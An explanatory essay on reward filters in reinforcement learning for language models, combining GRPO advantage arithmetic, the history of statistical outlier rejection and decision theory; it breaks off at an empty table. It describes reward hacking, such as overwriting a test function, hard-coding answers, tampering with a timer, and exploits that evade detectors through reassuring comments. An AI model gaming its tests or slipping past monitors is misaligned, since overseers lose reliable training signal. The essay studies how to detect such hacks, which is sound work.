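# When reinforcement learning should reject a surprising high-reward result

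## What a reward filter does and how it can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers use it on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, and it suits tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The training depends on those checks being accurate. An attempt that scores far better than expected may use a good strategy nobody had thought of (a discovery), or it may take advantage of a flaw in the scoring (an exploit, often called a reward hack). A training team can guard against exploits with a reward filter, a rule that withholds the ordinary reinforcement from certain high-scoring attempts. The filter can also catch discoveries, and how much harm this does depends on how the filter treats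 them.

### How a score becomes a push

The model being trained is called the policy because it gives a probability to each action it might take. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, and the reward is the number that the scoring procedure gives that attempt. In each round of training, the policy produces several rollouts of the same task, the scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

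*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a well-known run of this kind. Each step used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. Rewards were based on fixed rules. A program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the submitted code against test cases, and a second reward depended on the layout of the response. The rules did not constrain the reasoning that led to the answer. Over the run, the policy's accuracy on competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

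The method behind that run was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced and which Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, call the standard method for reasoning. GRPO judges each rollout against the others on the same task, by a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

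A positive advantage makes all the word fragments in a rollout more likely in their contexts, and a negative advantage makes them less likely. The size of the advantage determines how strongly the update raises or lowers their probabilities.

If one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds and scores 1 and the other fifteen score 0, the mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √(1/16 × 15/16), about 0.242. The success has an advantage of 15/16 ÷ 0.242, which is √15 or about 3.87, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. (The derivation in *SPPO* (2026) starts from the sample standard deviation, which would make the success's advantage 3.75.) *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) gives the general form for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1−p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1−p)). Rarer successes therefore get larger advantages. A success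 in an evenly split group gets 1, while a lone success in a group of 64, the size that Shao and colleagues used, would get about 7.9.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) notes that part of this effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. The lone success then has an advantage of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for a success in an evenly split group, so its advantage is still larger, but by less. Two other parts of the method limit the update. Clipping limits how much one batch can gain by changing a rollout's probability, and a KL penalty discourages the policy from moving its probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model.

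On hard tasks, a filter that acts on lone successes affects almost all of the learning signal, because the policy has little else to learn from. Hou tested a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, and under one prompt it got 0.08% of them right. At that rate, a group of eight responses fails entirely 99.4% of the time, and a run of 200 steps would sample 6,400 groups to find about 40 that contain any success. The other groups provide no learning signal, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Under another prompt, where the model began at 0.23%, two training runs that differed only in their random seed reached 8.9% and 1.3%. According to Hou, the results differed because the few responses that happened to be correct early on dominated the updates.

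### Dropping, zeroing and penalising

Suppose the filter's detector, which may be a test, a classifier or a judging model, flags the one success among the 16 rollouts. The filter can screen the rollout (drop it from the update), set its reward to 0, the score of a failure, or impose a penalty that lowers the reward further, say to −1. The table gives the resulting advantages for this group and for a group of 16 with four successes, one of them flagged.

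| Response to the flag | One success: flagged rollout | One success: each failure | Four successes: flagged rollout | Four successes: each other success | Four successes: each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.87 | −0.26 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Screen it | no push | 0 | no push | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| Set reward to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.48 | +2.08 | −0.48 |
| Set reward to −1 | −3.87 | +0.26 | −2.32 | +1.81 | −0.26 |

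For the lone success, screening and zeroing have the same effect. The remaining rewards are all 0, so they have no spread and the task contributes nothing to the update. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards groups with no spread and samples more tasks until the batch is full. The penalty turns a push of 3.87 towards the successful rollout into an equal push away from it. It also gives each of the fifteen failures a small push upwards, so training favours the failures over the success.

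Screening a rollout and setting its reward to 0 have different effects once any other rollout in the group succeeds. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a screened rollout is left out of the group's mean and standard deviation and adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. A rollout whose reward is set to 0 stays in the group as a failure, so it receives a mild penalty in such a group.

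If the flagged success was a discovery, screening it out mostly means that the policy doesn't learn from it in that step. The policy stays about as likely to produce it, although it loses some probability as training makes rival strategies more likely, and a later group may contain it again. A penalty directly lowers that probability, so there are fewer chances to notice the discovery. For example, a strategy that the policy tries on average once in 16 rollouts has a 64% chance of appearing in a group of 16, but a 40% chance if a penalty halves that frequency. Wrongly penalizing a discovery therefore does more harm than wrongly screening it out. When the flag is right, a penalty is better, because an exploit that is only screened out stays about as likely and could get past the detector in any later group.

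The size of a penalty can matter less than whether it puts a flagged success above or below the failures. GRPO's advantages stay the same if every reward in a group shifts by the same amount or is multiplied by the same positive factor. If fifteen failures share a higher score, a lone flagged success therefore gets an advantage of −3.87 whether its reward is −0.1 or −100. In the coding tasks of Wong and colleagues, a program earned 3.0 for passing all the tests and another 0.5 for compiling, and the penalty for a flag was half, equal to or double the 3.0. Suppose one program passes and is flagged, while the other fifteen compile but fail the tests and aren't flagged. The half-size penalty lowers the success's reward to 2.0, which is still above the failures' 0.5, so its advantage stays at +3.87. The equal penalty lowers the reward to 0.5, level with the failures, and the advantage becomes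 zero. The double penalty lowers it to −2.5, and the advantage becomes −3.87.

### Exploits, discoveries and three kinds of surprise

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as earning high reward "in a way the system designer would not want if they understood". An exploit is therefore a rollout that earns high reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing what the designers wanted. A discovery does what they wanted, but with a strategy they did not expect. Both definitions depend on the designers' intentions. The reward captures these only imperfectly, so a filter has to rely on indirect signs.

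The coding tasks of Wong and colleagues contain a clear exploit. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the program. A program can replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name, and an empty function is enough to pass. Some programs may overwrite the tests and also solve the problem. Wong and colleagues sensibly put these in a separate category, because they tamper with the scoring but still deliver what the designers asked for.

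The usual example of a discovery is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and saw only after the game that it was brilliant. Go has an exact score, so there was no doubt that the win was real. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward may be faulty, a strategy that nobody understands may be good and new to humans, or bad and so unfamiliar that the scorer misjudged it. They do not expect people to be able to tell which in general. Google DeepMind (2020) had already attributed both kinds of strategy to the same ingenuity in the trained agent and placed them on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart.

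A rollout can be surprising in three ways. Its strategy may be improbable under the policy (the exact wording of any long answer is too improbable to be a useful test). It may score above expectation, which is what the advantage measures. Or it may work in a way that its overseers do not understand. A rollout often has some of these properties without the others. For example, a textbook solution to a problem that the policy usually fails scores far above expectation but is easy to understand. Overwriting a test function is improbable early in training and scores well, but any programmer who reads the code can quickly see what it does.

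Two of the three also gradually stop working as training reinforces an exploit. The exploit becomes the policy's normal behaviour, so a detector that looks for rollouts improbable under the current policy no longer flags it. Once every rollout in a group uses the exploit successfully, its advantage is zero, so a detector based on advantage misses it too.

### What the detector looks for, and its two errors

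Some methods restrain anything unusual. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed that parameter updates changed direction far more in runs that hacked the reward than in clean runs, so they confined each update to directions taken from a clean reference. Their method doesn't require a description of cheating, and it restrains the whole update rather than individual rollouts.

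Other filters flag responses that match a description of cheating. Wong and colleagues gave a judging model a general description of reward hacking, including output that meets the evaluation's criteria without solving the task, and had it rate each response from 0 to 10. They also trained probes, small classifiers that take the policy's internal activations as input. They trained the probe for the coding tasks on examples of deception and related behaviour in unrelated material.

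A detector that flags unusual results will tend to flag legitimate discoveries too, because discoveries are unusual by definition. A detector that works from a description of cheating can let a strange solution through if it doesn't resemble cheating. But it can miss exploits that the description doesn't cover, and it can flag legitimate work that looks like a trick.

Either kind of filter can make two errors. False acceptance means reinforcing an exploit as a legitimate success. Suppose a task asks for a function that finds the shortest route through a road map, and the tests use three maps. A rollout writes a function that stores three answers and picks one by the size of the map. The function passes, the detector misses the exploit, and training makes stored answers more likely. False rejection means treating a discovery or other legitimate success as an exploit. Suppose a task asks for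 the sum of all multiples of 3 below some very large number, and its designers expect a loop. A rollout gets the sum from a one-line formula. The judging model flags the function as a stored answer because it shows no visible computation and contains an unexplained constant.

The literature uses "false positive" for both errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, uses the term for a wrong answer that the scorer accepts. Wong and colleagues use it for a legitimate rollout that the detector flags, so their usual target of a 5% false-positive rate means flagging one legitimate rollout in twenty.

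A filter also runs after the scorer and can act only on what the scorer has rewarded. Gupta and Joshi audited 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and most had failed over language, formatting or notation. A discovery that loses its reward in this way never reaches the filter. GRPO also amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including wrong answers. Shao and colleagues, who introduced GRPO, wrote that training methods "fully TRUST" the reward signal, and noted that even one carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning contained about 20% wrong labels.

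A detector's error rate matters less if its errors are random. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which are unrelated to anything in the response, from systematic ones, which follow some feature of it, such as a keyword or a format. A policy can learn to produce the feature behind a systematic error, but it can't learn to trigger a random one. A detector that misses 5% of exploits at random catches any given form of the exploit 19 times in 20, however long training lasts. If the 5% it misses are instead exactly the exploits that carry a reassuring comment, each one that gets through may be the only success in its group, and training then strongly reinforces writing the comment. False rejections can also steer a policy. A filter that penalises every one-line formula will, over enough groups, produce a policy that writes loops.

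## The statisticians' argument over rejecting outlying data

Early astronomers and surveyors also had to weigh false rejection against false acceptance. In 1755 Roger Boscovich estimated how much the Earth is flattened at the poles from five measured lengths of a degree of latitude. Each of the ten possible pairs of measurements gave a different answer. Averaging all ten answers gave 1/255, and leaving out the two most discrepant gave 1/195. Boscovich printed both figures and was satisfied with neither, according to Harter (1974), in *The Method of Least Squares and Some Alternatives*. The modern value is about 1/298, so leaving out the two answers made his estimate less accurate.

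Statisticians call a reading an outlier if its residual, meaning its distance from the average, is unusually large. They call a reading spurious if a blunder or gross error has affected it. Anscombe (1960) remarked in *Rejection of Outliers* that an observer usually cannot check directly whether an outlier is spurious and has to guess. In reinforcement learning, the outlier corresponds to the surprising success and the spurious reading to the exploit.

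### Rules for drawing the line, from Bernoulli to Wright

In a 1778 memoir, Daniel Bernoulli objected to using any cutoff to reject outlying readings. The astronomers of his day threw out readings that seemed too far from the truth and gave the rest equal weight, so a small difference could decide whether a reading counted fully or not at all. Bernoulli allowed rejection only when some accident had made a reading suspect.

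Daniel Bernoulli had earlier worked out a way to give readings different weights. His nephew Jean Bernoulli, in *Mean to take among observations*, described a draft that Daniel had shown him in 1769. The calculation starts from the ordinary mean and draws a semicircle around it, with a radius equal to the largest error that the observer could make. Each reading's weight is the height of the semicircle above it. The weighted mean becomes the centre of the next semicircle, and the process repeats until the estimate stops changing. In the draft's example, the readings are 0, 900 and 1,200 and the radius is 1,000. The ordinary mean is 700, which gives first weights of 0.71, 0.98 and 0.87. The estimate rises to 750, then 771, then 780, and settles near 790. The outlying reading at 0 still counts, but less than the others.

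The method that Daniel printed in 1778 has the opposite effect. It uses the semicircle as the probability curve for errors and chooses the value that makes the actual readings most probable. A semicircle allows no error larger than its radius, so the chosen value must lie within one radius of the farthest reading. For the same three readings, the method gives about 641, which is closer to the stray reading than the ordinary mean is. Whether an outlier should get less weight or more therefore depends on what one assumes about how errors arise.

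The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel wrote in 1838 that he had never rejected an observation merely because its residual was large. He gave every completed observation equal weight because he believed that only following this rule strictly could keep arbitrary choices out of his results.

The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce proposed the first rejection rule based on probability in 1852. His criterion rejects doubtful readings if the probability of the whole set of errors, with those readings kept, is smaller than the probability of the remaining errors multiplied by the probability of making exactly that many abnormal observations. In 1863 William Chauvenet offered a simpler rule, which rejects any of n readings whose deviation from the mean has a probability below 1/(2n) under a bell curve. For ten readings, the threshold is 5%, or 1.96 standard deviations from the mean.

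Peirce's and Chauvenet's criteria can disagree about which readings to reject. *Peirce's criterion for the elimination of suspect experimental data* (Ross, 2003) works through ten pressure readings with a mean of 98.6 and a standard deviation of 5.02, two of which, 89.0 and 90.0, looked too low. Peirce's cutoff for one doubtful reading among ten is 1.878 standard deviations, or 9.43, so it rejects 89.0, which lies 9.60 below the mean. The cutoff for two doubtful readings is 7.88, so it also rejects 90.0, which lies 8.60 below the mean. Chauvenet's cutoff is 9.84, which keeps both readings. Rejecting them raises the mean from 98.6 to 100.9. Each low reading makes the other harder to reject, because it inflates the standard deviation that sets the cutoff. MathWorld describes Peirce's criterion as less prone to this masking, since it sets its threshold for several rejections together.

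George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, rejected Peirce's approach in 1856. He held that probability theory fails for extremely large errors, and that the size of a residual alone can never justify rejection. In 1884 Thomas Wright offered a more practical rule, advising anyone processing another person's readings to reject those with residuals above five "probable errors", or 3.37 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this rule discards only about one good reading in a thousand.

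Anscombe compared how often these rules reject readings when nothing is wrong. The table applies his approximate rates to 10,000 good readings.

| Rule | Good readings rejected | Lost from 10,000 in sets of 10 | Lost from 10,000 in sets of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce, Chauvenet | about 1 per 2n | 500 | 50 |
| Wright | about 1 per 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Most later rules | about 1 per 20n | 50 | 5 |

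Chauvenet's rule rejects at least one reading from a set of ten good ones about 40% of the time. The later rules came from statisticians who had adopted 5% as the usual standard for a significance test, which checks whether a result is too extreme to put down to chance. They applied the 5% to each set of data, so a set of good readings would lose one or more about 5% of the time. Anscombe complained that nobody had explained why 5% should be the right rate, or even seemed to have asked.

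### What the size of an outlier leaves open

Several writers of the period saw that a rejection rate could not settle whether to reject outlying data. Edgeworth argued in *On Discordant Observations* (1887) that the methods disagreed because each suited a different cause of error. If every blunder is larger than any ordinary error, a person can remove the blunders by common sense. If the two overlap in size, a rule will discard some good readings, but Edgeworth thought that this loss might be worth accepting to get rid of serious mistakes. The choice depended on whether the person doing the calculation wanted to be right as often as possible or to make the least serious errors.

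He also corrected a mistake by Augustus De Morgan, who had counted the digits in the first 608 places of π and found too few sevens. A shortfall that large has a chance of about 1 in 46 for a digit named in advance. But De Morgan picked out the seven because it deviated most, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of the ten digits deviates that much, which is about 1 in 5. The best rollout in a large batch needs the same correction, because it was picked for its high reward.

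M. H. Doolittle, writing in the same year as Wright, distinguished uninstructive errors, which are blunders such as pointing the telescope at the wrong object, from instructive errors, which indicate that something is wrong with the other observations. The larger the error, the more important it is to reject the reading if the error is uninstructive and to keep it if the error is instructive. An observer therefore cannot tell from the size of an error alone whether to reject the reading. The economist William Stanley Jevons had warned in 1874 that neglecting a divergent result may mean neglecting "the possible clue to a great discovery".

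### Anscombe's insurance policy

Anscombe thought all these rules were based on the wrong question. A significance test suits someone who wants to know whether spurious readings occur, but a chemist who applies a rejection rule every day already believes they do and wants protection from them. Anscombe compared the rule to a householder's fire insurance and asked what the premium is, how much protection the policy gives if there is a fire, and how much danger of fire there is.

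He measured the premium and the protection using the variance of the final estimate, which is its average squared error when the estimate is right on average. The premium is the percentage by which the rule increases that variance when every reading is good. The protection is how much the rule reduces the average squared error when some readings are spurious. He noted that any other measure of loss would work in principle.

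His main example, Rule 1, assumes that the standard deviation σ of a good reading is known from experience. Let ȳ be the mean of n readings and z the residual with the largest magnitude. For a chosen constant C:

estimate = ȳ, if |z| is at most Cσ

estimate = ȳ − z/(n − 1), if |z| is greater than Cσ

The second line is the mean of the other n − 1 readings. The rule removes at most one reading. Removing every reading beyond the cutoff could discard the whole sample, since one wild value can pull the mean far from all the good readings.

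When all the readings are good, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) × (1 + E(T²)/(n − 1))

T is 0 if the rule rejects nothing. Otherwise, T² is (z²/σ²) × n/(n − 1). E(T²) is the average of T² over many samples. The variance would be σ²/n without the rule, so the premium is E(T²)/(n − 1). A stricter cutoff makes T nonzero more often and raises the premium.

For four readings, Anscombe's tables give C = 2.795 for a premium of 2%. Suppose σ is 1 and the readings are 9.8, 10.0, 10.2 and 14.0. Their mean is 11.0 and the largest residual is 3.0, which exceeds 2.795, so the rule drops the 14.0 and the mean becomes 10.0. If the last reading had been 13.6, its residual would have been 2.7, and the rule would have kept it and given a mean of 10.9. On good data, this cutoff rejects about one reading in 800 and raises the variance of the estimated mean from 0.25 to 0.255, as if the chemist had taken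 3.92 readings instead of four.

The protection can be far larger. Suppose one of the four readings carries an extra error of 8σ. Without a rejection rule, the mean has an average squared error of (σ²/4) × (1 + 64/4), or 4.25σ². Rule 1 nearly always rejects such a reading and leaves the mean of three good ones, whose average squared error is about 0.33σ². *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples* (Guttman and Smith, 1969) later defined protection as the fractional reduction in this error, which is 92% here.

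These figures show why Anscombe's householder "does not bother much" about the exact danger of fire. The rejection rule adds 0.005σ² to the mean squared error for each good set of four and removes about 3.9σ² for each set spoiled by an error of 8σ. It therefore reduces error overall if more than about one set in 800 contains such an error. In 1868, E. J. Stone had tried to base a rule on the frequency of gross errors. He supposed that a given observer makes one in every m readings, and called m the "modulus of carelessness". Cockayne (1962) pointed out in *Treatment of Outlying Observations* that such a rule is unreliable when the estimate of m is poor.

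The rejection rule protects only against large errors. A spurious reading with an extra error of about 3.7σ has an even chance of escaping rejection. When the extra error is 2σ, Anscombe's approximate formula gives a slightly larger average error with the rule than without it. The rule also needs a reliable σ. If the chemist has only three readings and must estimate σ from them, a rule with a 2% premium rejects an extreme reading only when it lies more than 82 times as far from the middle reading as the other extreme does. Anscombe called this rule "utterly useless and absurd".

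His results favoured Wright over most of the other authors. For a fixed premium on simple samples, the share of readings to reject changes little with sample size, and for large samples a premium of 1% gives exactly Wright's cutoff of 3.37. The same approximation, though rough at so low a cutoff, gives a premium of about a quarter for Chauvenet's rule on ten readings.

### Anscombe's conditions in reinforcement learning

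A training team could use premium and protection to compare reward filters, but it couldn't reuse Anscombe's numbers, because they are for readings that scatter around one true value in a bell curve, and rewards of 0 and 1 don't. GRPO also takes its standard deviation from the group itself, so a lone success among 16 rollouts always lies 3.75 sample standard deviations above the mean, and each of two successes lies 2.56 above it. Peirce's cutoffs for 16 readings, as reproduced by Ross, are 2.106 for one doubtful reading and 1.807 for two, so the criterion would reject the successes in both cases. Three successes would all stay, because each lies 2.02 above the mean, which is under the 2.106 cutoff. Peirce's criterion would therefore remove a successful solution, good or bad, when only one or two rollouts in the group use it, and keep it when three or more do.

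Anscombe also listed three conditions that he and earlier authors had assumed, and warned that they may not hold in practice. The first is that whatever makes one reading spurious does not affect neighbouring readings and is unrelated to the value the reading would otherwise have had. The second is that the computation takes negligible effort. The third is that the rule uses no prior knowledge of the quantity being estimated.

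Training breaks both parts of the independence condition. A chemist who misreads a scale on Monday is no more likely to misread it on Tuesday, but when a filter misses an exploit, the update makes that exploit more probable in every later group, so the harm from one false acceptance keeps growing. Exploits are also related to the true result. An exploit gains most on a task that the policy can't solve honestly, because an honest attempt would have scored 0. False high scores are therefore concentrated on the tasks where true performance is lowest. Gross errors in a laboratory can also make a result too high or too low, whereas training reinforces only the flaws that raise the score.

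It was reasonable to ignore computation when the rule required one subtraction per reading, but a reward filter may have to run a judging model on a long program or ask a person to read it. Anscombe said that where such effort matters, the premium has to include it. That favours a quick first test and a closer look at the rollouts it flags, provided the first test doesn't miss the exploits that matter.

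Prior knowledge can help identify which reading to reject. In one of Anscombe's examples, an experiment produces nine yields, and three of the residuals are equally large, at more than four times their standard deviation. A single blunder could have caused all three, but the residuals alone can't identify the wrong yield. A rule that ignores prior knowledge would have to discard all three readings, and therefore the whole experiment. But an experimenter knows that yields can't be negative, so two of the readings can't be the mistake, and the third, 13.9, looks like a slip for 3.9. Someone who opens a high-scoring program and finds that it has replaced the test function is likewise using knowledge that no analysis of the scores would supply.

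The purpose of the data matters even more than these conditions. Anscombe's chemist wants an average, so good readings are nearly interchangeable. Losing one of four raises the variance of that set's average from σ²/4 to σ²/3. Edgeworth even described a wrongly discarded reading as "not a particularly good one". In reinforcement learning, the discarded rollout may be the best in the batch or the only success in its group. The premium for a reward filter should therefore include lost discoveries, which the variance of an average doesn't measure.

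### Giving outliers less weight

Robust statistics, which developed from ideas like those in Daniel Bernoulli's draft of 1769, looks for methods that a few bad readings cannot distort. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits the American statistician John Tukey with first recognising how badly some standard methods perform when the data depart only slightly from the assumptions. The median is the simplest robust estimate. The median of the readings 9.8, 10.0, 10.2 and 14.0 is 10.1, and it would still be 10.1 if the last reading were 1,400.

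Trimming drops a fixed number of readings from each end of the ordered data. Winsorizing, named after Charles Winsor, replaces them with the nearest readings that remain, so the 14.0 would become 10.2. Guttman and Smith also studied a milder version that pulls an outlier back only as far as the cutoff. Tukey preferred Winsorizing because he wanted to reduce the influence of extreme readings without removing it. Huber recounts that trimming turned out to do this too. An extreme reading still affects a trimmed mean a little, because its presence changes which other readings are trimmed.

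Anscombe had a reservation about using the median when most of the variation in a crop or an industrial process is real, because the quantity that matters is then the mean yield, which the median does not measure. The same objection applies to a policy that rarely succeeds. In a group with one success and fifteen failures, the median reward is 0, and Winsorizing the success also sets its reward to 0, which has the same effect as screening it out.

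A filter could instead multiply the advantage of a flagged rollout by some fraction. At a quarter weight, the advantage of a lone success in a group of 16 falls from 3.87 to 0.97. Discoveries and exploits would both still become more likely, only more slowly, and a policy that keeps encountering the same exploit will eventually learn it from small updates. Partial weight mainly delays that learning, which is useful if somebody inspects the rollout in the meantime.

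Huber passes on Tukey's advice that it is proper to run a standard method and a robust one side by side and to worry only when the results differ enough to matter, in which case "you should think hard". A training team could compare each update with and without the flagged rollouts. Removing one success changes the update little on an easy task with 12 successes in 16 rollouts, but completely on a hard task with only one success, so that single success is the rollout most worth a person's attention.

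In remarks published in 1960, William Kruskal, a statistician at Chicago, urged scientists always to report apparent outliers, however they handled them in the analysis. They should do so even when they believed they knew the cause or had a good reason for the rejection. Anscombe agreed, with one exception. An observer who was sure that a reading came from a blunder, and had no interest in blunders, could forget it without losing anything. If the reading came from real variation in the thing under study, the observer might leave it out of the average but should still report it. A filter follows this advice if it saves the rollouts it rejects, with the reason for each, because false rejections can't be found once the rollouts are deleted.

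### Rejecting data after seeing the answer

All these rules assume that someone chooses the cutoff before knowing which readings it will remove. Robert Millikan, who measured the electron's charge, is the best-known example of a scientist who decided which readings to keep one at a time. He watched charged oil drops rise and fall in an electric field and calculated the charge on each. He held that every charge was a whole multiple of one unit. Felix Ehrenhaft in Vienna claimed to have found charges smaller than that unit, so a drop with an anomalous charge was evidence in their dispute. In his 1913 paper, Millikan reported 58 drops and told readers that they were "not a selected group" but all the drops studied over 60 consecutive days.

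His notebooks contain many more. The historian Gerald Holton counted 140 runs in them in 1978, dating from October 1911 to April 1912. Beside the calculations, Millikan had praised some results as beautiful and fit to publish and dismissed others as too far off to use. Holton thought Millikan's belief in a single unit of charge helped him decide which runs to trust. Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, counted 175 drops in 1981. Of these, 107 dated from 13 February 1912 or later, the same period as the published drops, so Millikan had left out 49. Franklin found plausible experimental reasons for many of the omissions, but Millikan seemed to have excluded a few only because of their values. Including the omitted drops barely changed the calculated charge and mainly made the result look less precise. Franklin's calculation is good support for Millikan's value for the charge, but not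 for his statement that he had made no selection.

Millikan's published value for the electron's charge was about 0.6% too low, mostly because he used the wrong viscosity for air. That error affected every drop, so no rule for rejecting outliers could have found it. In a 1974 talk at Caltech, Richard Feynman said that later experimenters moved towards the correct value only gradually. He said they searched for mistakes when a result was well above Millikan's and looked less hard when it was close.

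Physicists now guard against this with blind analysis, which hides the answer until they have fixed the rules for keeping and discarding data. Frank Dunnington used an early version in the 1930s to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His result depended on an angle inside the apparatus. He had his machinist set the angle close to a known value, and measured it exactly only after finishing the rest of the work. Until then he couldn't tell whether discarding a reading would bring him closer to the accepted figure. Other physicists add a secret number to the data and remove it at the end.

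A training team can use part of this method by fixing the filter's threshold before seeing which rollouts it will remove, and by showing a judging model or human reviewer the rollouts without their rewards. A reviewer who knows that a program scored far above expectation has a reason to search it for tricks, and may find something that looks like one.

Hiding the rewards also makes it natural to review low-scoring rollouts along with high-scoring ones, which a reward filter never does. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rollouts really solve their tasks, but the scorer fails 20 of them over formatting and passes 20 exploits. It reports 100 successes, the correct total. A perfect filter on high scores removes the 20 exploits and leaves 80 successes, so the policy looks worse than it is, and training still pushes it away from the 20 good solutions that the scorer failed. Gupta and Joshi's audit of responses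 that checkers had rejected suggests that such losses can be large. An unusual solution is especially likely to be wrongly failed, because the scorer's designers didn't have it in mind when they wrote the checks.

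## Decision theory on accepting, rejecting or checking a result

Anscombe's premium and protection measure the harm and benefit of a rejection rule over many sets of data. A training team also has to decide whether to reject individual rollouts. For a surprising success, that decision depends on how likely it is to be an exploit and on how much harm would come from accepting an exploit or rejecting a genuine success.

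### The threshold for rejecting and the value of a check

Let p be the probability that the rollout is an exploit, Le the cost of reinforcing an exploit and Ld the cost of losing a discovery. For simplicity, assume that every surprising success is either an exploit or a discovery. Accepting the rollout then has an expected cost of p × Le, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Ld. Rejecting is cheaper when

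p > Ld/(Le + Ld)

If accepting an exploit and rejecting a genuine result are equally bad, a team should reject a rollout when it is more than 50% likely to be an exploit. If accepting an exploit has a loss (Le) of 10 and rejecting a genuine result has a loss (Ld) of 40, the threshold rises to 80%. The team should then accept a rollout that is 70% likely to be an exploit, because the expected loss is 7 from accepting it and 12 from rejecting it.

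Often the team can also run an independent check, meaning a test that does not rely on the scoring that produced the high reward, such as running the program on new inputs or asking an engineer to read it. Suppose the check is always right and running it incurs a loss of c. The total loss is then c, whatever the rollout turns out to be. Checking has a lower expected loss than accepting when p is above c/Le, and a lower expected loss than rejecting when p is below 1 − c/Ld. If c is 2, checking is the best choice when p is between 0.2 and 0.95.

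| Probability of an exploit | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 36.0 | 2.0 | Accept |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 | Check |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | Check |
| 0.97 | 9.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Reject |

A check is most useful at the old threshold of 0.8, where accepting and rejecting both have an expected loss of 8. If checking adds a loss of more than 8, it is never the best choice.

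Real checks make mistakes, which narrows the range of p in which checking is the best choice. If a check recognises 90% of exploits and clears 95% of discoveries, its expected loss is 2 + p × 0.1 × 10 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 40 = 4 − p, and the range runs from about 0.36 to 0.92.

The losses also depend on what the filter does to a rollout it rejects. Because screening mostly just delays a discovery, it might lower Ld from 40 to 5, and the threshold for rejecting would fall from 0.8 to one third. But a screened exploit can still get past the detector later, so a fuller calculation would add a loss for correctly screened exploits, which would raise the threshold again. Le is harder to estimate, because the harm from a false acceptance keeps growing.

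### What a flag means when exploits are rare

The probability p depends on how common exploits are as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose 100 surprising successes include 5 exploits and 95 discoveries, and the detector catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate work. On average it flags 4.5 exploits and 4.75 discoveries, so about half of the flagged successes are discoveries. If it instead wrongly flags 50% of unfamiliar legitimate work, and all the discoveries are unfamiliar, it flags an average of 47.5 discoveries, which make up about 91% of the flagged successes.

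At the costs above, a flag from either detector doesn't justify rejecting a rollout without checking it. When the first detector flags a rollout, the chance of an exploit is 49%, so the team should check it. When the second flags one, the chance is only 9%. Accepting the rollout then has an expected cost of 0.9, which is less than the cost of a check, so the team should ignore the flag.

A flag multiplies the odds of an exploit by the detector's hit rate divided by its false-positive rate. That ratio is 18 for the first detector and 1.8 for the second. For a flag to bring p to 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1), exploits must already make up about 18% of surprising successes with the first detector and 69% with the second. Exploits become more common as training reinforces them. Once they make up 60% of surprising successes, a result flagged by the first detector has a 96% chance of being an exploit, and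 rejecting it without a check becomes the choice with the lowest expected loss.

A low overall false-positive rate can hide a high rate on the rollouts that matter. If one legitimate rollout in fifty is unfamiliar, a detector that flags half of those and 4% of the rest has an overall false-positive rate of about 5%. A team that tests this detector mainly on routine solutions would therefore measure a rate close to 4% and could miss that it flags half of the unfamiliar legitimate ones.

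### Whether a higher score makes an exploit likelier

When every success earns a reward of 1, the reward cannot help separate exploits from discoveries. When rewards vary, a higher reward is evidence of an exploit only if exploits are more likely than legitimate work to produce a reward of that size.

Consider an invented task of making a program run faster. Legitimate speedups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1.5 times, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in base-10 logarithms. About two thirds of them therefore lie between 0.75 and 3 times. Exploits, such as a program that tampers with the timer, are equally likely anywhere on the logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 times. Before anyone sees the speedup, the chance of an exploit is 5%. Bayes' rule then gives

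p = 0.05 × e(s) / (0.05 × e(s) + 0.95 × g(s))

where e(s) and g(s) are the densities of exploits and legitimate speedups at the observed speedup s. At 10 times, e(s) is 0.333 and g(s) is 0.031. An exploit is about eleven times as likely as legitimate work to produce that result, but it started at odds of 1 to 19, so p is 36%.

The table compares this assumption with two others, a wider bell curve and Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The t distribution looks much like the first bell curve near the centre but has a heavier tail.

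| Legitimate speedups | 3 times | 10 times | 30 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
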